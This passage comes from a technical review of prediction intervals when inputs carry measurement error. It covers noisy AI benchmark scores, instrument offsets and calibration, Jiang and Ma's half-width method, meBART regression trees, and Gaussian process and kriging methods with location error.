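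Shrinkage can also reverse the order of two predictions. One stand has a density of 116 with a standard error of 28, and another has a density of 105 with a standard error of 20. After shrinkage, the predicted defoliation is 65% for the first stand and 70% for the second. The actual defoliation was 100% and 97.5%. Two stands are weak evidence, but they illustrate a problem with count data. Standard errors tend to rise with density, so this method shrinks high counts the most. The standard errors are also estimates. If the subplots in a stand miss the patches where eggs are concentrated, both the density and its standard error will be too low, and the analyst will trust a bad reading. Estimating how the error variance depends on density across all the stands would reduce this risk.

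### AI benchmark scores as inputs

A benchmark is a set of test questions for AI models, and a model's score is its average over those questions. If the true input is the model's accuracy p on all questions of that kind, a score from n independent questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 8.4 percentage points with 30 questions (the number in each year's AIME mathematics contest), 4.6 with 100 and 1.4 with 1,000. If true accuracies vary among models with a standard deviation of 10 points, the corresponding reliability ratios are about 0.59, 0.83 and 0.98.

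The formula overstates the noise when all the models answer the same questions. An unusually hard set of questions lowers every score, and a regression's intercept absorbs this shared error as long as the benchmark stays the same. Only the remaining error, each model's own luck with those questions, affects the predictions.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, predict the scores of untested models from their size, the amount of their training data, and the scores of other models in the same family. The data cover 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. Each score follows a beta distribution, which is confined to values between 0 and 1. Its mean μ depends on four hidden abilities, and its variance is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), with a separate φ for each benchmark. To construct an interval, they repeatedly

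- draw the statistical parameters from their estimated distribution;
- draw the family's abilities, given the scores of its other members;
- draw a score for the new model from the beta distribution.

The middle 95% of the simulated scores form the interval.

This method accounts for question noise indirectly, through φ. If scores varied only because of which questions were sampled, 1 + φ would equal the number of questions. A smaller φ means that scores also vary for reasons the four abilities do not explain. The noise affects both the final draw and the inference about the family, where a score from a noisier benchmark gets less weight. But the method estimates φ from the scores without using the number of questions, so the estimate would be wrong for a model tested on only a tenth of a benchmark.

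Nearly all the intervals contained the observed scores of about ten held-out models, including Qwen-2-72B and Llama-3-70B. This is encouraging but does not measure coverage precisely, because an error in one model's estimated abilities affects its intervals on several benchmarks. Cai and colleagues also found that the variation of scores around their mean contributed more to the intervals' width than estimation error did.

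Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predict the missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, using a method in which two hidden factors explain most of the differences. To build intervals, they train a small neural network to estimate the size of the error in each predicted score. They divide the actual errors on other held-out scores by the network's estimates, then multiply each new estimate by the 90th percentile of these ratios. The resulting 90% intervals are about 27 points wide.

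The actual errors include question noise in both the known scores and the predicted one, so the intervals account for its average effect. But they do not adapt directly to the number of questions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos record that number for each benchmark but do not give it to the network. The network's inputs are the disagreement among prediction methods and features of the score table, such as how many scores are known. Suppose half the benchmarks have 100 questions and half have 1,000, all else is equal, and the errors are normal. At 70% accuracy, using the same 90% interval of this width for every benchmark would cover about 88% of scores on the shorter benchmarks and 92% on the longer ones. The gap would be larger for a 30-question contest.

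Noise may also matter when choosing which benchmarks to run. The search for the most informative inexpensive set of ten benchmarks selected both AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute the choice of such near-duplicates to noise averaging, since the second contest measures much the same ability again.

Testing a model on more questions reduces only some of the error in its score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite evidence that scores can change by 1 to 3 points between runs and by more than 5 points between harnesses, the software that administers and marks the test. If a developer runs all its models through a harness that adds 5 points to their scores, testing them on ten times as many questions will not remove those 5 points.

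### Offsets that averaging cannot remove

In the running example, suppose an analyst fits the model with accurate instruments but makes predictions with one that reads 1 too high. The prediction is 1.6 too high at every true input, and coverage of 1.6W ± 4.02 falls from 95% to 88%. About 12% of outcomes lie below the interval and only 0.3% above it. If the instrument reads 2 too high, coverage is about 65%.

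Averaging several readings makes this worse if the analyst narrows the interval to account for the averaging. The table assumes that the training inputs were averages of the same number of readings, taken with accurate instruments.

| Readings averaged | Interval | Coverage, no offset | Coverage, offset of 1 | Coverage, offset of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6W ± 4.02 | 95% | 88% | 65% |
| 4 | 1.88W ± 2.73 | 95% | 73% | 23% |
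| Very many | 2W ± 1.96 | 95% | 48% | 2% |

Averaging more readings reduces the independent noise but not the offset they share. The slope multiplies this offset in the prediction, so the outcome is more likely to fall outside the interval when the slope is steep or the interval is narrow. Repeated readings can't reveal the offset, because it cancels out of the differences between them. An error variance estimated from repeated readings therefore leaves out any error they share, as does a standard error from subplots that one observer counted.

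A constant offset does not affect predictions if the same instrument supplies the inputs for both training and use. If the instrument always reads 1 too high, the fitted intercept falls by 1.6 to compensate. The fitted slope compensates for a constant scale error in the same way. Predictions become biased when somebody replaces or readjusts the instrument, or applies the model to readings from another one.

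### Training on many instruments

An analyst can prepare for new instruments by training the model on readings from many instruments. Suppose the offsets are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. In a direct fit to these readings, the offsets act as additional noise, and the prediction interval approaches 1.33W ± 4.93. Across new instruments of the same kind, this interval has 95% coverage on average, but coverage for any one instrument depends on its offset.

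| Offset of the instrument | Coverage of 1.33W ± 4.93 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 67% |

About one instrument in twenty has an offset larger than 2 in either direction, and these instruments account for nearly a fifth of all misses. The owner of such an instrument will see frequent misses, nearly all on the same side, while most other owners will see a miss less than one time in twenty.

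The number of instruments matters more here than the number of readings. Ten thousand readings from five instruments contain only five offsets, and a variance estimated from five normal values has a standard error of about 70% of the variance. If a model includes a separate intercept for each instrument, it can estimate their offsets and achieve 95% coverage with the narrower width of 4.02 on new readings from the same instruments. On new instruments, whose offsets it has not estimated, that interval would cover only 88% of outcomes on average. To detect this undercoverage, the analyst has to set aside all the readings from some instruments instead of a random selection of readings.

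A few comparisons with known outcomes can correct the predictions from an individual instrument. The average prediction error over k pairs of readings and known outcomes estimates the effect of the instrument's offset. If the analyst keeps the slope of 1.6, the variance for the next outcome is 4.2(1 + 1/k). With two pairs, the corrected interval is about as wide as the one fitted to many instruments, and with ten pairs it extends 4.21 to each side. The corrected interval has 95% coverage for every instrument, whatever its offset, as long as the offset stays constant. Instruments that drift need new comparisons from time to time.

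### Instrument calibration lines with error on both axes

Laboratories usually deal with offsets by measuring standards, which are samples or settings with known values. They fit a line to the instrument's responses to the standards and use it in reverse to convert later responses into values. In *Error-in-variables models in calibration*, Lira and Grientschnig (2017) point out that the standards' values are never known perfectly, and that treating them as exact can be grossly inadequate. They review the conventional methods for this problem and develop a Bayesian alternative, with a detailed example that infers the flow through a flow meter from a new response.

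The effect on the interval depends on whether the standards have independent errors or a shared one. Let the line have slope b, the response have noise variance s², and the true value of each standard differ from its stated value by an independent error with variance u². This is Berkson error, so it does not bias the slope. For a value inferred from one new response, the variance is approximately

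[s² + h(s² + b²u²)] / b²,

where h is 1/n plus a term that grows with distance from the average standard. The errors in the standards make the line less certain, but they don't affect the new response. The residuals from the line, however, have variance s² + b²u², so an interval based on them is too wide. With b = 1, s = u = 0.5 and ten standards, the correct interval near the middle of the line extends 1.07 to each side, whereas the one based on residuals extends 1.45 and has 99% coverage. To separate s² from u², the laboratory can measure each standard several times.

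A shared error has the opposite effect. Suppose a technician dilutes one stock solution to make all the standards, and the stock is 2% stronger than its label says. The points can still lie exactly on a line, but every later result will be 2% too low. At a concentration of 50, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and an otherwise exact line, a nominal 95% interval of ± 0.98 would cover the true value only 48% of the time. If stock solutions vary with a standard deviation of 2%, that interval's coverage averages about 62% over many batches, and a correct 95% interval would be ± 2.2. Adding more standards from the same stock would not help, but a standard from a different supplier could reveal the error.

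Chemists also need intervals for concentrations predicted from spectra, which record how much light a sample absorbs at many wavelengths. Faber and Kowalski (1997) noted that the existing formulas for two common methods, principal component regression and partial least squares, allowed for error in the reference concentrations but not in the spectra. They derived formulas that include both, assuming that the true concentration is an exact linear function of the true spectrum. Both methods accept some bias in return for lower variance, and an interval based only on variance would omit that bias, so they also gave considerable attention to estimating it. They used simulated data to illustrate the case of noisy spectra, and real data only for the case of exact inputs.

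For an exact linear relation with independent noise of variance σ_U² at each wavelength, propagating the errors gives an approximate prediction variance of

Bσ_U² + h(σ_Y² + Bσ_U²),

where B is the sum of the squared coefficients, σ_Y² is the error variance of the reference concentrations, and h is again a measure of uncertainty about the fit. If only the reference concentrations have error, this reduces to hσ_Y², which approaches zero as the training sample grows. The noise in the new spectrum does not, so an interval that omits it can become far too narrow.

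This formula still assumes that noise at different wavelengths is independent. With 100 wavelengths and a coefficient of 0.01 on each, B is 0.01, so independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 adds an error of only about 0.1 to the prediction. But if the whole spectrum shifts up by 1, for example because the lamp has aged, the prediction rises by 1.

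## Intervals built from a model of the measurement error

The corrections described so far mostly rely on formulas for straight lines and normal errors. A more general method works out the whole distribution of outcomes at a given reading and takes the interval from that. It needs

- an outcome model, f(y | x), for how the outcome depends on the true input;
- an error model, f(w | x), for the readings that each true input produces;
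- a population distribution, f(x), for how common each true input is.

Multiplying the error model by the population distribution and rescaling gives f(x | w), the distribution of the true input x given the reading w. Averaging the outcome model over f(x | w) then gives f(y | w), the distribution of the outcome given the reading. If this average has no simple formula, a computer can draw a true input from f(x | w), draw an outcome from f(y | x), repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the simulated outcomes as the interval.

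At a reading of 3 in the running example, this method gives the same interval as the direct fit, 0.78 to 8.82. Its advantage is that if the sensor gets noisier, the analyst can change the error model and keep the other parts.

The shape of the population distribution can greatly affect the prediction interval. In the population where the true input is either −2 or 2 with equal probability, both values are equally likely at a reading of 0, so the outcomes cluster around −4 and 4. The direct fit's interval, ±4.02, covers only 51% of them. An interval with 95% coverage must run from −5.64 to 5.64, although hardly any outcomes fall in the middle. Two separate ranges, −5.96 to −2.04 and 2.04 to 5.96, also cover 95% and have a total length of 7.8 instead of 11.3.

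### What the pairs cannot supply

Pairs of readings and outcomes are often not enough to determine the error model. In the running example, many error variances fit the pairs equally well, and the choice between them matters only when the noise or the population changes.

An analyst who knows the error distribution can estimate the population distribution of the true inputs from the readings, because the readings follow that distribution blurred by the error. Undoing the blurring is called deconvolution, but the estimates improve very slowly as data accumulate. Jiang and Ma therefore go too far when they call prediction "unachievable" even with a completely known error model because the population distribution is still missing.

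Spicker and Wallace (2019), in *Measurement Error and Precision Medicine*, describe three kinds of extra data that reveal the size of the error. In the running example they would work as follows:

- Validation data include the true input for some cases. Regressing it on the reading gives a slope of 0.8 and a residual variance of 0.8, which is f(x | w) itself.
- Replicate data contain repeated readings, whose differences reveal the error variance.
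- Instrumental data contain another variable that is related to the true input but not to the reading's error or the outcome's scatter. A second sensor will do, even one with an unknown scale and unknown noise. The covariance of its readings with the outcome, divided by their covariance with the first sensor's readings, gives the true slope of 2.

Spicker and Wallace consider validation data ideal but often unavailable. The distribution f(x | w) estimated from such data also applies only to similar populations, whereas an error variance estimated from repeated readings can be reused when the same sensor is used in a different population.

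When each case has two readings, Jiang and Ma suggest estimating the error variance from the differences between them and using their average as the recorded input. A new case with only one reading would then need a different error model, because a single reading has twice the error variance of the average.

### Earlier work on prediction

Carroll, Delaigle and Hall (2009), in *Nonparametric Prediction in Measurement Error Models*, agree that a flexible direct regression is enough when new readings have the same error distribution as the old ones. They address the case where the error distributions differ, for example when the data come from several laboratories and the new reading comes from another. Their method estimates the average outcome at a new reading without assuming a formula for the curve. It requires an estimate of the new reading's error distribution, and they point out that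 the problem has no solution without one.

Fan and Feng (2009), in *Comment*, give a simple explanation of the most favourable case, in which the training readings are cleaner than the new one. The new reading then behaves like a training reading plus extra noise. To predict at a new reading t, the analyst takes a weighted average of the training outcomes, where the weight of a case with reading W is the probability density of extra noise equal to t − W. These weights smooth the estimate, so the analyst doesn't have to choose how much to smooth, as a flexible regression would normally require. The error in the estimated average then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does when the analyst knows the curve's formula.

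In one simulation by Carroll and colleagues, 125 of the 250 training readings were as noisy as the new ones and the rest had half the error variance. Using all 250 readings reduced the average squared error of the estimated curve by 72%, compared with an ordinary flexible regression on the 125 that matched the new ones. When the other 125 had twice the error variance, using them reduced it by only 5%.

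They also used data on 598 people, who had each completed a food questionnaire twice and kept four food records, to predict protein intake in the records from a single questionnaire. In random subsamples of 100 people, the variance of the estimated curve was 51 when training on the average of each person's two questionnaires, compared with 92 for a regression on one questionnaire and 76 for a regression that treated the two questionnaires as separate cases.

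This work concerns the average outcome, and a better estimate of the average does not always give a narrower prediction interval. Carroll and colleagues consider deliberately adding noise to exact inputs to get the faster convergence, but they observe that outcomes vary more around their average at a given noisy reading than at a given exact input. In the running example, adding noise with variance 1 to an exact input would widen the interval from ±1.96 to ±4.02.

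*An Asymptotically Honest Prediction Set for the Multivariate Regression Model* (Huang and Huwang, 1999) concerns the coverage of prediction sets. Large-sample guarantees usually mean that coverage approaches the stated level, such as 95%, for any fixed parameter values. At every sample size, however, some other values may still give very poor coverage. A set is asymptotically honest if its worst coverage over all parameter values approaches the stated level.

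Huwang (1996), in *Asymptotically honest confidence sets for structural errors-in-variables models*, noted that earlier confidence sets for models with noisy inputs had a worst-case coverage of zero at every sample size, even when the error variance was known. This can happen because calculating the corrected slope involves dividing by the variance of the readings minus the error variance. If the true inputs barely vary, that difference is close to zero and the estimated slope can be almost anything. Predicting from a noisy reading is easier because the direct slope needs no such subtraction. When the errors and inputs are normal, Huang and Huwang treat prediction from noisy inputs as a special case of a regression whose outcome contains measurement error. In a small simulation, coverage was close to the stated level.

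### Estimating the half-width

Jiang and Ma assume a formula for the outcome curve, but the inputs need not be normal and the curve need not be straight. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a working distribution for the true input. This is a guess, such as 30 evenly spaced values across a plausible range.
2. Estimate the coefficients of the outcome curve, using a method that Tsiatis and Ma published in 2004.
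3. Fix the centre of the interval at each reading, for example at the average outcome that the working distribution implies.
4. Treat the half-width ζ as an unknown parameter, and estimate the value for which Pr(|Y − centre| < ζ) equals the stated probability.

Jiang and Ma's interval keeps its overall coverage in large samples even if the working distribution is wrong. Suppose that in the running example the analyst knows the slope, the scatter and the error variance but believes that the true inputs have variance 1 instead of 4. The integration method would then give W ± 3.39, which covers only 83% of outcomes. Jiang and Ma's method would keep the poor centre, W, but its estimated half-width would approach 4.80, which restores 95% coverage. The resulting interval would be 19% wider than the direct fit's.

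This robustness comes from the estimating equations. For the coefficients, the method starts with the usual likelihood calculation under the working distribution, then subtracts a correction, found by solving a set of linear equations, so that the result averages zero at every true input. It therefore averages zero in any population, whatever its mix of true inputs. At each true input, the average of the equation for the half-width is proportional to the stated probability minus the coverage at that input. These differences cancel across the actual population when overall coverage is correct.

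An analyst could also find the half-width by counting how many outcomes in held-out data lie within a given distance of the centre, as conformal prediction does. Jiang and Ma replace the yes-or-no value counted for each outcome with a smoother quantity computed from the model. This makes the estimated half-width less variable, and its variance is the smallest possible in large samples if the working distribution is correct.

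The guarantee applies only to marginal coverage. In the example with the wrong population variance, W ± 4.80 covers 93% of outcomes at a reading of 3 but 72% at a reading of 6. The guarantee is also a large-sample one. Jiang and Ma prove that the coverage of a fitted interval is, with high probability, within a multiple of √(log n / n) of the stated level. That multiple grows without limit as the parameters become harder to identify, so their result is not an honest guarantee in Huang and Huwang's sense.

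To shorten the interval, Jiang and Ma move its centre at each reading to wherever an interval of the current width would contain the most probability, then re-estimate the width and repeat. They also suggest trying several working distributions and keeping the shortest result, without adjusting for having tried several. This is reasonable in large samples, but in small ones the shortest interval is likely to be one whose width came out too small by chance.

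*PRESCCO* (2026) also uses working models to estimate a half-length, but for a right-censored input, meaning that for some people we know only that its value exceeds a certain number. In data from Enroll-HD, a study of Huntington's disease, its 90% intervals for four clinical scores covered 90% to 91% of outcomes.

### Does direct regression waste information?

Jiang and Ma ran simulations to test their objection that direct regression discards knowledge of the outcome curve. They used three curves: a quadratic, the sine of a quadratic, and a bell-shaped function of a quadratic. The working distribution was correct in one set of simulations. In the other set, it was uniform although the true inputs were normal.

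The table compares the average widths of 90% intervals from the measurement-error model with those from a flexible direct regression, over 100 simulated datasets. Coverage was 89% to 91% for the model-based intervals and 88% to 92% for the direct ones.

| Working distribution | Curve | Model-based, n = 100 | Direct, n = 100 | Model-based, n = 500 | Direct, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Quadratic | 4.02 | 4.38 | 3.97 | 4.05 |
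| Correct | Sine | 1.95 | 2.01 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Correct | Bell-shaped | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Wrong | Quadratic | 2.91 | 3.41 | 2.79 | 2.68 |
| Wrong | Sine | 1.54 | 1.82 | 1.61 | 1.56 |
| Wrong | Bell-shaped | 0.91 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With 100 cases, the model-based intervals were 3% to 15% narrower than those from the direct method. With 500 cases, the advantage fell to 2% to 6% when the working distribution was correct and disappeared when it was wrong. Knowing the formula helps most when data are scarce, since a flexible regression can estimate much the same relationship from a few hundred more pairs. The model-based widths were still more stable with 500 cases, with a standard deviation across datasets between a third and two-thirds of that for the direct method.

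The comparison also favours the model-based method, because it used the correct formula for the curve and the correct size of the input error. Jiang and Ma did test it with the wrong shapes for the error distributions. When the scatter had heavier tails than the model assumed and the input error was uniform instead of normal, coverage with 500 cases was 88% to 89%. The direct method's coverage was also about 88% when it used a comparable formula for the width. Setting the width from held-out cases kept both methods' coverage at about 90%, so it is the safer choice when the analyst doubts the model.

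Direct regression assumes less about the curve, but it needs enough pairs and conditions that stay the same. Spicker and Wallace accept the argument for direct regression in some models but warn that it is not always clear when the argument applies. The model-based interval is worth the extra work for an analyst with 100 pairs and a well-established formula. It adds little for an analyst with thousands of pairs from the same sensor and population, unless conditions are about to change.

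### The Alzheimer's application

Jiang and Ma applied the methods to 669 people in a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. They predicted the logarithm of the concentration of amyloid-β 42, a protein fragment, in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. The noisy input was a PET scan measurement of amyloid in the brain, so a good prediction could spare patients a second examination. They fitted the models to a random two-thirds of the people, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 100 times.

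The 90% intervals from all the methods covered close to 90% of outcomes, but this is weak evidence because Jiang and Ma had adjusted the tuning parameters until average coverage in the test samples was 90%. They plot the interval widths without giving the numbers. In the plots, the widths from their own estimators varied less from one split to the next than the widths of intervals based on held-out cases.

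From experience, they set the standard deviation of the scan's error to 10% of the standard deviation of the readings. That implies a reliability ratio of 0.99, so there was little error to correct. If the scans are that precise, the application barely tests how the methods cope with noisy inputs.

Jiang and Ma also used the intervals for diagnosis, classifying a person as having Alzheimer's if the lower limit was below the average for patients with the disease. They scored this rule by the chance that it ranks a patient above a healthy person. The average score was 0.774 for the model-based method and 0.778 for direct regression, and this difference was much smaller than the variation between splits.

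### Regression trees with unknown inputs

A regression tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether it exceeds 0.3, and predicts one number for each set of results. Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) add up the predictions of many small trees. BART produces many plausible fits rather than one best fit, and the variation among them measures the uncertainty. *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (McCoy, Wooten and Peterson, 2026) extends BART to noisy inputs with a method called meBART.

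In their model, McCoy and colleagues treat each true input as another unknown to estimate. They assume that the true inputs are normally distributed and that each reading equals the true input plus normally distributed error. The error variance must be known, and they suggest estimating it from separate data or from repeated readings taken close together.

The computer repeatedly updates the trees, then the scatter variance, then every true input. To update an input, it proposes a random new value near the current one and compares how well the two values fit the outcome, the reading and the population distribution. It always accepts a better value and sometimes accepts a worse one.

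Suppose a training case in the running example has a reading of 3 and an outcome of 4, and the current value of its true input is 3. The computer proposes 2, which fits the reading less well but the outcome much better, because the average outcome for a true input of 2 is 4. Overall, the new value is 8.4 times as probable, so the computer accepts it. From 2, it would accept a move back to 3 only 12% of the time. With the slope and variances held at their true values, the accepted values would average 2.1, compared with an estimate of 2.4 from the reading alone.

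McCoy and colleagues tested the method on four functions of a single input:

- a jump from −1 to 1 at zero;
- a sine wave;
- a cosine wave whose sign flips at zero;
- a staircase with four levels, rising on both sides of zero.

The true inputs had a standard deviation of 0.3, and the input error and the scatter each had a standard deviation of 0.1, so the reliability ratio was 0.9. Each function had 100 simulated datasets, each with 100 training cases and 100 test cases. The typical error in meBART's estimates of the true inputs was about 0.8 times the error in the readings. Shrinking the readings towards the mean would reduce the error only to 0.95 times that in the readings, so most of the improvement came from using the outcomes.

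McCoy and colleagues scored the predictions with exact test inputs and again with noisy ones. With exact inputs, meBART had a lower median squared error than ordinary BART for all four functions. With noisy inputs, the two performed similarly, and meBART's results were more variable for the two functions that jump at zero. McCoy and colleagues explain that meBART estimates the sharp jump in the true relation, while ordinary BART estimates the gentler curve that relates outcomes to readings and so makes smaller errors near the jump. They acknowledge that a model that ignores measurement error may predict better from noisy inputs.

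This explanation makes sense if meBART predicts by evaluating the fitted function at the reading. For the jump, about 10% of readings have the opposite sign from the true input. Evaluating the exact function at the reading therefore gives a mean squared error of about 0.42, whereas averaging the function over the true inputs that could have produced the reading gives about 0.30. An interval that takes the exact function at the reading plus or minus 1.96 scatter standard deviations covers only about 85% of outcomes.

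McCoy and colleagues measured coverage in a second simulation, with five noisy inputs and error standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.2. The coverage of meBART's 95% credible intervals was closer to 95% than ordinary BART's at every noise level. They graph the coverage but do not report the intervals' widths. In their applications, "credible interval" means a range for the average outcome, not for a new one. If it means the same here, the coverage does not measure how often meBART's prediction intervals contain new outcomes. As in the first simulation, meBART's prediction errors were similar to BART's when the test inputs were noisy and smaller when they were exact, by a margin that grew with the noise.

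They also applied both methods to two medical datasets. The first covered 375 patients who had received stem cell transplants. The input was the diversity of each patient's gut bacteria, measured imprecisely from a stool sample, and the outcome was the number of days until the transplanted cells began producing blood. With both methods, the estimated time fell sharply as diversity rose from very low levels and then levelled off. The second dataset related body mass index to self-reported exercise in 809 people. For these data, meBART estimated a smoother, roughly J-shaped curve, with body mass index rising slightly at very high levels of exercise.

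The test inputs in both applications were as noisy as the training inputs. The table gives the mean squared error, with standard errors, from five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set.

| Outcome | BART | meBART |
|---|---|---|
| Days until the cells produce blood | 19.1 ± 2.7 | 19.5 ± 2.9 |
| Body mass index | 61.0 ± 3.5 | 60.0 ± 3.2 |

The differences are well within the standard errors. McCoy and colleagues plot 95% prediction bands for both datasets but do not count how many held-out outcomes fall inside them. The model also assumes that measurement errors average zero, which does not hold in the exercise data for people who overstate their exercise. McCoy and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work.

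## Gaussian processes and neural networks with noisy inputs

Gaussian processes and neural networks, like regression trees, can learn a curve without a formula for its shape. Their standard versions treat the recorded inputs as exact. A flexible model that estimates its noise variance from noisy pairs can still have the right marginal coverage while conditions stay the same. Several tests have nevertheless found undercoverage. The implications depend on whether the intervals are for the true function (the average outcome at a true input) or for a new outcome, which also includes scatter.

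Gaussian process regression treats the unknown function as random. It assumes in advance that the function's values at any set of inputs are jointly normal, with values at nearby inputs highly correlated. A common choice gives two values a distance d apart the covariance

τ² exp(−βd²),

where τ² is the variance of the function at any one input and β sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. Combining these assumptions with data gives a distribution over the functions consistent with both, as Damianou, Titsias and Lawrence (2014) explain in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty on the Inputs of Gaussian Process Models*. The prediction at a new input is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, and its variance is smallest close to the training inputs. An interval for a new outcome must also include the noise variance. Analysts usually estimate that variance, τ² and β together,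 by finding the values that make the training data most probable.

### Converting input noise into outcome noise

With noisy inputs the exact calculation becomes intractable, because a normal distribution passed through a curved function is no longer normal. McHutchon and Rasmussen (2011), in *Gaussian Process Training with Input Noise*, approximate the curve near each reading by its tangent. An input error U then moves the outcome by about U times the slope, so the noise variance at a reading w becomes

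σ² + f′(w)²σ_U²,

where f′(w) is the slope of the fitted curve. The slopes depend on the fit and the fit depends on the slopes, so the method alternates between them:

1. Fit an ordinary Gaussian process and calculate its slope at each training reading.
2. Add the squared slope times σ_U² to the noise variance of each training outcome.
3. Adjust all the parameters, including σ_U², to make the data as probable as possible.
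4. Recalculate the slopes from the new fit and repeat.

The slopes take little computation because the fitted curve is a weighted sum of covariance functions, whose derivatives have simple formulas. *Accounting for Input Noise in Gaussian Process Parameter Retrieval* (2020) uses the same approximation in remote sensing.

McHutchon and Rasmussen illustrate the method on a function close to a square wave, with flat stretches joined by steep jumps. They generated 60 points with an input error of standard deviation 0.3 and scatter of standard deviation 0.05. An ordinary Gaussian process estimated the scatter at 0.16, because it fitted a single noise level to the whole curve, including the large misses near the jumps. On the flat stretches, its 95% interval for a new outcome therefore extends at least 0.31 to each side, when about 0.10 would be enough. The corrected method estimated the scatter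 at 0.052 and the input error at 0.305, and its intervals widened only near the jumps. The two fitted curves were very similar.

For 1,000 new noisy readings, the average log probability of the outcomes was 0.42 with the ordinary process and 0.89 with the corrected one. McHutchon and Rasmussen do not report coverage. The ordinary process's intervals may well have covered about the right share of outcomes overall, but too many on the flat stretches and too few at the jumps, as happens with any constant-width interval for a curved relation.

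The method can estimate the input error from the data because the output noise that this error causes depends on the slope. On a straight line the slope is constant, so the method reduces to an ordinary Gaussian process. In the running example, the fitted line has a slope of 1.6 and a residual variance of 4.2. Given the correct input error variance of 1, the method attributes 1.6², or 2.56, of the residual variance to input error and the remaining 1.64 to scatter. The true scatter variance is 1, but the prediction interval is still right because the total variance is right.

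Curvature does not guarantee good estimates either. In simulations of a pendulum, the true noise standard deviations were 0.2 for the angle and 0.4 for the angular velocity, but the estimates averaged 0.33 and 0.80.

A tangent approximation also omits the variance caused by a function's curvature. Suppose the outcome is X² plus scatter with variance 1, and the inputs are those of the running example. The fitted curve is flat at a reading of 0, so the approximation gives a variance of 1 there, but the actual variance is 2.28. An interval of ±1.96 around the correct average would cover about 85% of outcomes at that reading. McHutchon and Rasmussen expect the approximation to work when the input noise is small, and suggest that the noise should not exceed the distance over which the function changes appreciably.

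Another approach is to treat every true input as an unknown, as the tree model meBART does. Damianou and colleagues approximate the joint distribution of the function and its inputs by optimising a simpler one. This avoids a tangent approximation but requires a model of how the true inputs are distributed.

### Averaging the covariance over location errors

In spatial statistics, where the input is a location, Gaussian process prediction is called kriging. In 2003, Cressie and Kornak proposed a version that adjusts for location error by averaging the covariance function over the possible errors. Cervone and Pillai (2015), in *Gaussian Process Regression with Location Errors*, extend it to prediction intervals and test their coverage.

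In their model, an outcome recorded at location s actually comes from s + u, where u is a random displacement. If the displacement in each of p dimensions is normal with variance σ_u², the covariance between outcomes at two different recorded locations a distance d apart changes from τ² exp(−βd²) to

τ² (1 + 4βσ_u²)^(−p/2) exp(−βd² / (1 + 4βσ_u²)).

With two dimensions, τ² = 1, β = 0.1 and σ_u² = 1, location error lowers the covariance at a distance of 1 from 0.90 to 0.67. At a distance of 5, it raises the covariance from 0.08 to 0.12, because the true locations may be closer together than the recorded ones. As two recorded locations approach each other, the covariance approaches 0.71 instead of 1, so outcomes recorded at almost the same place can differ considerably.

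Part of the effect of location error looks like ordinary outcome noise, which spatial statisticians call a nugget. A nugget lowers the correlation between outcomes by the same factor at every distance, but location error also changes how fast the correlation falls with distance.

If an analyst ignores the location errors and assumes almost no nugget, the fitted surface must change steeply between two nearby records with different outcomes. Cervone and Pillai prove that without a nugget, adding one badly placed observation can make the expected squared error arbitrarily large. Adjusting for the location errors gives such pairs of nearby records less influence.

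Their simulations used 54 observed locations on an eight-by-eight grid and predicted outcomes at the other ten, with 100 datasets for each combination of parameters. These ten locations were known exactly, so coverage refers to a new outcome at a known true input. They compared ordinary kriging, adjusted kriging, and a sampling method that draws plausible true locations given the outcomes.

| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals, parameters known | Coverage of 95% intervals, parameters estimated |
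|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kriging | as low as 4% | far too low in some settings |
| Adjusted kriging | 95% | far too low in some settings |
| Sampling the true locations | 95% | at least 85% |

The 4% figure comes from the setting with β = 0.1 and σ_u² = 1, where the nugget variance was only 0.0001. Ordinary kriging treated the outcomes as nearly exact measurements of a smooth surface at the recorded locations, but the true locations were about a grid step away. Adjusting for this displacement reduced the typical prediction error by up to 79%.

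When the analyst estimated the covariance parameters and the nugget, ordinary and adjusted kriging predicted about equally well. Cervone and Pillai explain that estimating the nugget partly corrects for the neglected location error, because the fitted process then allows nearby outcomes to differ. The 4% coverage therefore applies to an analyst who fixes the noise at a value suited to exact inputs, which is the same mistake as using laboratory intervals in the field. Some of the remaining undercoverage arises because both kriging methods treat the estimated parameters as exact. The sampling method accounts for that uncertainty, although it also used a known location error variance.

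*Gaussian Processes with Input Location Error and Applications to the Composite Parts Assembly Process* (2020) reaches a compatible conclusion about point predictions. As observations accumulate, kriging with any fixed nugget becomes as accurate as kriging adjusted for location error. With few observations and large location errors, the adjusted method can be much more accurate.

Even with known parameters, the two 95% figures in the table mean different things. The errors of adjusted kriging are not normal, so Cervone and Pillai calculate the error distribution by averaging over the displacements. The adjusted kriging interval has 95% coverage over repeated datasets, but the share of locations it covers within one dataset may be systematically higher or lower. The sampling method's interval has 95% coverage given the observed outcomes, if the model is right.

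They also applied the methods to northern hemisphere temperatures for summer 2011, averaged over grid cells five degrees wide. A smooth temperature field must equal its cell average somewhere in the cell, so they treated each average as a reading from an unknown point, typically about 100 km from the centre. Allowing for this displacement with the sampling method widened some intervals by as much as 0.1; for comparison, most temperature anomalies lay between −1 and 1. The largest changes were in the Arctic, where the cells are closest together. They gave no coverage figures for this application.

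### When location error improves a prediction

Cervone and Pillai found that location error can make a prediction more accurate. The table shows the mean squared error of the best linear prediction at an exactly known location, based on a single observation in one dimension with no nugget, τ² = 1 and β = 1.

| Recorded distance to the new location | Displacement variance 0 | Displacement variance 0.5 | Displacement variance 3.5 |
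|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

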